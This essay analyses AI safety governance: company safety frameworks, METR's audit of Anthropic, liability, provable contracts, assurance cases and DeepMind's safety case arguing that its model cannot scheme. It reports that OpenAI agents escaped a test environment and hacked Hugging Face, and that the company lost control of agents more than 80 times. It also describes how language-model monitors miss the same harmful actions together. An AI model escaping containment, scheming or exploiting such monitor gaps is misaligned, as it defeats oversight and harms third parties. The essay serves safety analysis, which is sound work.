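The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards they will add as their models become more dangerous. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

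A sensible argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint prevents less harm once a rival has introduced the same danger. But if every company has such a clause, a single careless release could loosen the rules for all of them. These clauses are direct evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise.

Reporting has been imperfect too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because they have different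 baselines and METR's data run to October. But METR also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time. It isn't obvious which way that influenced its reporting, because rapid progress attracts investors but also alarms regulators.

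California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a failed assumption that a test environment was isolated. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from that environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. He says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and that the state is singling it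 out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The Los Angeles Times reports, however, that OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" resources to intervene sooner when its models misbehave. Such spending is better evidence of commitment than a published promise, although OpenAI announced it only after the attack had done damage.

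Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish unwelcome conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits the August report with disclosing alarming facts that the company did not have to reveal. After METR published its findings, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

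A few incidents at two companies show that the same company can act responsibly on one occasion and fall short on another, so a guarantee meant to last for years has to hold even when the company falls short. The incidents are too few to establish how often incentives defeat safeguards.

### How far liability helps

If victims can make a company pay for the harm it causes, the company gains a financial reason to take care. In the manager example, this liability raises h. With v = 1, full liability (h = 1) produced care of 0.33. If victims prove only 40% of their claims, h falls to 0.4, the best reward for speed rises to 0.8, and care falls to 0.13.

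Liability is weakest as a deterrent for the worst disasters. A company with £10 million that causes £1 billion of harm can pay for only 1% of it, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other 99%. Insurance can help if the insurer inspects the company, but the insurer has limited money too.

The penalties in California's case may also be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more.

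Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, thinks liability can work for today's AI but will fail for more powerful systems. Victims can sue only if they know whose AI harmed them, and anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it anonymously. A capable AI might also break into computers and erase the evidence. He suggests that cloud providers, social networks and drone makers could refuse to deal with any AI that lacks a signed record of its origin and changes. This would help on participating networks, but he would rather prevent harm than trace it afterwards.

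### What a theorem about incentives assumes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce a chosen result. Its theorems are as rigorous as any about software, but they rest on assumptions about what people want and know, which are harder to check than assumptions about how a processor behaves.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR was studying Anthropic at the time and found it speeding up. Amodei may have been entirely sincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Suppose two companies each have these payoffs:

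| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does. They therefore both race and get 1, although they would both get 3 by slowing down. Now suppose they agree to slow down, and an inspector detects racing with probability d and imposes a fine of F. Racing then pays 4 − dF or 1 − dF on average, so slowing down is the better choice in both columns whenever

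**dF > 1.**

A fine of 2 and a 60% chance of detection are enough, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This is a proof that both companies will slow down, under these assumptions:

- **Payoffs.** The numbers in the table are right. If the first company to automate its research could capture the whole market, racing alone might be worth 6, and a fine of 2 would no longer deter it.
- **Information.** The inspector really does detect 60% of violations, and the companies believe this.
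- **Enforcement.** Somebody can collect the fine, even from a company that has become very powerful or has gone bankrupt.
- **Behaviour.** Each company acts on its average payoff, and nobody inside it races for the sake of prestige or a personal bonus.
- **Participants.** No third company stays outside the agreement.

Regulators could make the result less fragile by setting a fine far above the minimum. To know how large a fine is enough, they would still need an upper limit on what a company could gain by racing. The companies know the most about that gain, and they have a reason to understate it.

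*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises this way of describing people and institutions. It argues that an AI which does exactly what its operator wants can still harm society if the operator's goals are bad, so institutions need to be aligned together with AI systems. It proposes describing human values more richly than payoffs or preferences do, to distinguish what people lastingly care about from what they happen to choose. This strengthens the case for looking beyond the AI model. But these richer descriptions are harder to put in a formula than payoffs, so capturing more of what matters makes proof harder.

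### Audits and provable contracts

An outside auditor can raise the chance of detection and make care measurable. If an auditor could measure care perfectly in the manager example, with v = 1 and h = 1, the company could pay a reward of 1 for each unit of care as well as each unit of speed. The manager would then choose care of 1.33, four times as much as before, and keep speed at 0.33. This improves care more than any other change to the example.

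Auditors may measure paperwork rather than safety. The company would then be rewarding documents, much as a school that rewards test scores ends up rewarding test practice. Dutch inspectors found the right procedures on file at Moerdijk and excused behaviour they could have treated as violations. Leveson cites an official report on the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which found that the safety review had set out to show the aircraft was safe rather than to look for dangers.

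METR's work shows that an audit can do more than this. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that its argument overlooked a large acceleration of research before full automation (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). It published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the company was likely to change after the criticism (METR, 2026).

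METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although it uses access and computing credits from AI companies. Its main weakness is that it sees only what a company agrees to show it. Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from METR's November report. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give them. A legal right of access would be much stronger than access that a company chooses to grant.

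Omohundro's preferred remedy is the provable contract, which allows an action only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the rules. He argues that such contracts could govern auctions, negotiations and elections, as well as what a single AI may do. He also wants people to define the rules in advance instead of approving each action, because people are slow and a powerful AI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them.

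The travel company could use a modest version. Secure hardware would hold the only password to the refund account and enforce the £200 limit. Changing the limit would take signatures from both the company and an outside auditor. If L is the limit, an engineer could prove that

**L changes only if both parties have signed the new value.**

This would stop a manager from quietly raising the limit at the end of a bad quarter, even if the manager controlled the AI model and every other computer in the company. It deals directly with the company's power to switch off its safeguards, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how the manager thinks.

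A provable contract also leaves the company several ways to avoid its constraints. It could open a second bank account, or replace the auditor with one who signs anything. It could also refuse to install the hardware unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required it, because the contract can make a commitment hard to break but doesn't give the company a reason to make one. Omohundro accepts that provable contracts would have to fit into the legal system. Such contracts can also enforce only constraints that someone can state precisely, which nobody can yet do for "take reasonable care."

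### Would covering the company do more harm than good?

Manheim objects to making provable safety wait for solutions to social problems. He agrees that organisational problems are critical, but thinks it is counterproductive to make them part of problems that engineers can solve. He compares this to refusing to write secure code until criminals can no longer trick employees into revealing passwords. That would delay the code and apply mathematical proof to a problem it doesn't suit.

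He is right that the refund check should come first, because it prevents real losses today, whether or not anyone ever finds a formula for a good company. But his argument doesn't justify leaving the company out of the description of the guarantee. An honest supplier could say that it has proved the limit for a stated version of the software, and name who may change that version and who would notice. The supplier could write this in an afternoon without solving any social problem, and the customer would know where the proof stops.

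Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use, declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He says he supports verification as one method among several, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that a plan to replace general AI with verified software would be "uncompetitive", because ordinary programs will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also doesn't think people could stop at passive tools that only give answers, because anyone can use a few lines of code to turn such a tool into an agent, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot.

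This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's original hope that verified programs would take over most of the work of neural networks. It is a weaker objection to putting a monitor around a network, because the travel company can keep its language model and still enforce the refund limit. But monitors can also reduce performance. In tests by Garby and colleagues, adding CaMeL's policies reduced the share of banking tasks that agents completed by about 30 percentage points. If only one company accepted such a loss, it could lose its customers to a rival with no monitor, and the safer design would disappear from the market.

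Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore also a reason to pay attention to incentives. If a law required every travel company to enforce a refund limit, none would lose business to a domestic rival by enforcing it. Foreign companies might still escape the law, and legislators would have to choose a rule that inspectors could check. Compliance would also cost companies less as engineers built monitors that blocked fewer legitimate tasks. That may do more to keep the monitors switched on than any theorem about the companies that run them.

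## How can proofs at some layers be combined with weaker evidence at others?

Suppose a large customer is deciding whether to rely on the travel company's refund agent. The company has a proof about its payment check and measurements of how often its managers refuse bad requests, but only a judgement about whether it will keep its controls in place next year. Engineers in aviation, railways and other dangerous industries combine evidence of such different strength in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. They usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

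Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that an assurance case consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument divides the claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support directly with evidence. The evidence may be a proof, a test, a record of past use or an expert's judgement.

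The refund agent's limits allow it to pay out at most £35,000 between weekly reviews. The company's top claim could be that improper payments will not exceed this amount in any week next year. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Chance that it fails within a year |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code enforces the written rules. | Machine-checked proof | 0.01% |
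| The written rules mean what the company intended. | Comparison with past decisions by staff | 2% |
| Other agents do not get round the rules. | Tests of the agents together, signed messages | 1% |
| Managers refuse improper requests. | Trials with planted requests | 3% |
| The company keeps its controls in place. | Record of past changes, judgement | 5% |

Rushby wants the step from the sub-claims to the top claim to be deductive, so that if all five sub-claims are true, the top claim must be true. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt this step or the evidence for a sub-claim. For example, an employee who knows the bank password could make improper payments without using the agent. None of the five sub-claims rules this out, so the company has to add a sixth or limit the top claim to payments the agent makes.

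### Adding the chances of failure

If any one of the five failures is enough to cause the loss, the chance of a loss is at most their sum:

**0.01% + 2% + 1% + 3% + 5% = 11.01%.**

This upper bound holds whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is slightly lower, about 10.6%.

If engineers made the code proof a hundred times more reliable, its contribution would fall from 0.01% to 0.0001%, and the total would still be about 11%. Halving the chance that the company removes a control would lower the total to about 8.5%. The 3% for managers may be optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. That figure makes sense only if improper requests seldom reach a manager.

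Rushby applies the same rule to confidence in an argument, where the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. If ten premises are each 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 90% certain. If one premise drops to 50% and the other nine stay at 99%, this lower bound falls to 41%.

An argument with many parts therefore needs very high confidence in each one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small piece of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. The piece had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole piece to reach 95%. They expect that level to be even harder to reach for a complete safety case, though they say several different arguments for the same claim might help.

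The 95% is confidence in the argument, which is separate from any probability of harm stated in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the record of a weather forecaster, who may definitely predict sun even though one in 20 such forecasts turns out wrong. If a safety case claims a one-in-a-million chance of harm but has a 5% chance of being wrong, the e + d bound on harm is still about 5%.

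Figures such as the 5% for the company usually come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing a panel of human experts with language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models share misconceptions.

### Multiplying them

The sum applies when every part has to work, but some layers back each other up, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases.

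A single shared cause can remove most of the benefit. Suppose three checks could each stop an improper refund: a language model, a manager and a daily comparison with the bank's records. Each has a 5% chance of failing during the year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. But suppose 2 of those 5 percentage points come from the possibility that the company, short of money, switches off all three. If the remaining failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

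**0.02 + 0.98 × (0.03/0.98)³ ≈ 2.003%,**

or about one in 50. A fourth check that the company would switch off at the same time would barely change this.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. One is that developers may be unwilling to use a technique that has drawbacks, such as making a product less capable. Competition could therefore cause several technically different safeguards to fail at once.

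*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check compared each action with 174 fixed patterns, and the others were language models that judged whether to allow it.

| Pair of checks | Missed by both, if failures were independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|
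| Fixed patterns and a language model | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The fixed patterns and the language model made nearly independent mistakes, but the two language models let the same actions through almost five times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Some actions may be hard for any model to judge, and Yang could not separate this effect from a shared weakness in the models. Improving one check didn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern check's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three language models had let through.

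These results are encouraging for a company that checks actions with both ordinary code and a language model, but they don't show how well the two would work against an attacker. Nobody in the test adapted their actions to the checks, and a real attacker would look for actions that both miss. The developers had also used many of the test cases to improve the patterns. On a collection of cases from an unfamiliar area, the patterns missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked.

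Another difficulty is how to count an action that a check refers to a person. Yang reports that five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether these cases were counted as caught or missed. For the refund agent, referring a request to a manager is a success only if the manager refuses it.

Programs can share mistakes as well. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write the same program and found that the versions failed together more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, and the result was the same. In another study it covers, a majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. It also cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the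 models become more capable. A company that has one AI write its monitor, another test it and a third approve it may therefore have much less protection than three independent layers would give.

### When a proof and a test share a mistake

A proof and a test may both depend on the same specification. Rushby gives an example in which engineers use one specification to verify a program and to decide which test results count as correct. If the specification is wrong, the program can pass verification and testing despite the error.

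The refund rule that treated any change in a flight's status as a cancellation would pass a thousand such tests, even those in which the passenger had already flown. If the chance that the rule was wrong was 2% before the tests, it is still 2% afterwards.

Now suppose the right answers come from decisions that staff made last year, and that this comparison would expose a wrong rule 80% of the time. If a correct rule always passes, the chance that a rule which passes is wrong falls to

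**(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.4%.**

The total for the refund agent then falls from 11.0% to about 9.4%, a much larger reduction than a hundredfold better code proof would give. Aviation accidents show a similar pattern. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious aircraft incidents to faulty requirements, but none to software that failed to meet its requirements.

A record of use can add to a proof too. Let p be the probability that a system has no fault at all, and let f be the chance that a faulty system fails each time someone uses it. Rushby's formula for independent uses is

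**chance of n uses without a failure = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.**

Suppose the company is 90% sure that its payment check has no fault, and a faulty check would fail on average once in 1,000 refunds. The chance of 10,000 refunds without a failure is then just over 90%. If the check were known to be faulty, that chance would be less than one in 20,000.

In practice nobody knows f. Rushby shows that if p is above 90% and a tenth of the planned uses have succeeded, the chance of completing them all without a failure is well above p, even on the most pessimistic assumption about f. He thinks this explains how regulators can approve an aircraft type after perhaps 1,000 test flights when the fleet may eventually make hundreds of millions. A small fleet flies first, and its record supports flying a larger one. The travel company could similarly let its agent handle 1,000 refunds before allowing it 10,000.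 This works for accidental faults, but an attacker can wait to strike until the limits are higher.

### What the proofs still contribute

The risk left after the code proof adds little to the total of 11% because the proof has already removed most of the risk from bugs in the payment check. If the check were unproved and had a 20% chance of containing a bug that an attacker could use, the total would be about 31%. The proof therefore removes nearly 20 percentage points, and a better proof could remove almost nothing more.

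A proof also holds up against repeated attempts, unlike a filter that misses a small share of attacks. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker can't exceed the refund limit no matter how many times they try. Because this rules out a whole class of attacks, the company can concentrate its testing on the remaining ones, such as attacks on the login system and the code that reads the bank's records.

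Finally, a proof depends on stated assumptions, and the company can check many of them while the agent is running:

| Assumption | What the company can monitor | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The refund record matches the bank's. | Daily totals from both | Stop refunds until someone explains the difference |
| The rules mean what the company intended. | A weekly sample of refunds, judged by staff | Correct the rule and repeat the proof |
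| The transfer firm's agent reports honestly. | Phone calls to a sample of customers | Stop relying on its reports |
| Managers read requests. | Planted requests that they should refuse | Send each manager fewer requests |

Some bad results disprove an assumption, but others only make it less likely. If managers caught 19 of 20 planted requests in January and 15 of 20 in June, the company should be less confident in their reviews, but it shouldn't conclude that they never read the requests. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to update confidence in a safety argument while the system is in use, using measurements called safety performance indicators.

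An alarm may not make the company less likely to remove a control, but it can cut the time before anyone notices from months to a day. The alarm should preferably go to an outside auditor, because if the manager who removes the control can also silence the alarm, the two safeguards can both fail for the same reason.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson, who has studied how organisations lose control of safety, is a leading critic of safety cases, which she examined in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her main objections is that people who have to argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). In her testimony on offshore drilling, MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she warns of a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments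 that a system is safe but do little to make it safer.

Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe the process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, she argued that a company which must follow set steps can't choose which evidence the regulator sees. She doubted that American regulators could find enough people able to judge safety cases. She also said that some companies wanted safety cases in order to avoid strict standards, and that the US Navy's submarine safety programme had an excellent record without them. That record shows that an industry can be safe without safety cases, but it isn't evidence that using them makes an industry less safe. In the same discussion, Leveson warned against attributing accident rates to one style of regulation.

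Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, agreed that the bias was real but thought it affected every kind of regulation. A company can follow a prescribed process and produce perfect records of a review that found nothing because nobody looked hard. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias was so serious, the engineers who certify civil aircraft didn't show it "in spades". His example partly supports Leveson, because the main guidelines for aircraft software prescribe up to 71 objectives.

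In a 2020 review of criticisms of safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers write the cases only after finishing the system, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

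Rushby's remedy is to have several outsiders search for defeaters, because people find flaws in other people's arguments more easily than in their own. He also recommends starting from templates that many experts have examined. If the steps between claims are deductive, a theorem prover can check them without human bias, but it can't check whether a manager's trial with planted requests was realistic.

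Even a list of defeaters can mislead, because a company could raise 50 weak doubts, answer them all and present this as evidence of rigour. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt, so that a reviewer can examine the reasons. This seems the best answer to Leveson's objection, provided the reviewer has the time and independence to do so.

### The weakest claims in safety cases for AI

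Developers have begun to write safety cases for AI models. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds that Google DeepMind could use for misuse risks. The developer argues either that a model is unable to cause serious harm or that its safeguards withstand attacks by a *red team*, a group that tries to break them. Shah and colleagues want the red team to be separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots. They say red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but acknowledge that relating this to the overall risk needs more research.

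In 2025 DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings, to cause such harm. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

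*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after working on the case about one day a week for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for setting out its argument unusually clearly. But the first part of the argument relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers found little more than an intuitive analogy to support that claim.

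The reviewers also gave counterexamples in which faulty software caused large losses without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike failure was well above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, though Knight Capital's loss was below it.

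The safety case may also go out of date quickly. It depends on the model lacking the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness, but some of those abilities make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve them. The reviewers want such a case to state what observations would make it invalid, much as the travel company can list the results that would stop its refunds.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a later case that builds on DeepMind's and relies more on controls around the model. It includes a table of doubts about its argument. One, rated high and still unresolved, is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that two of the claims rest on the same indirect tests, so a flaw in those tests could undermine both.

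The table also lists the top-level target, a risk of 1 in 10,000, as an open problem, because the case neither derives this number nor assesses how confident anyone should be in it. By the sum rule, a case with only seven essential parts would need an average doubt of at most 1 in 70,000 per part to support that target. Engineers might achieve this for a small piece of verified code, but nobody has shown how to achieve it for a judgement about what an AI model cannot do.
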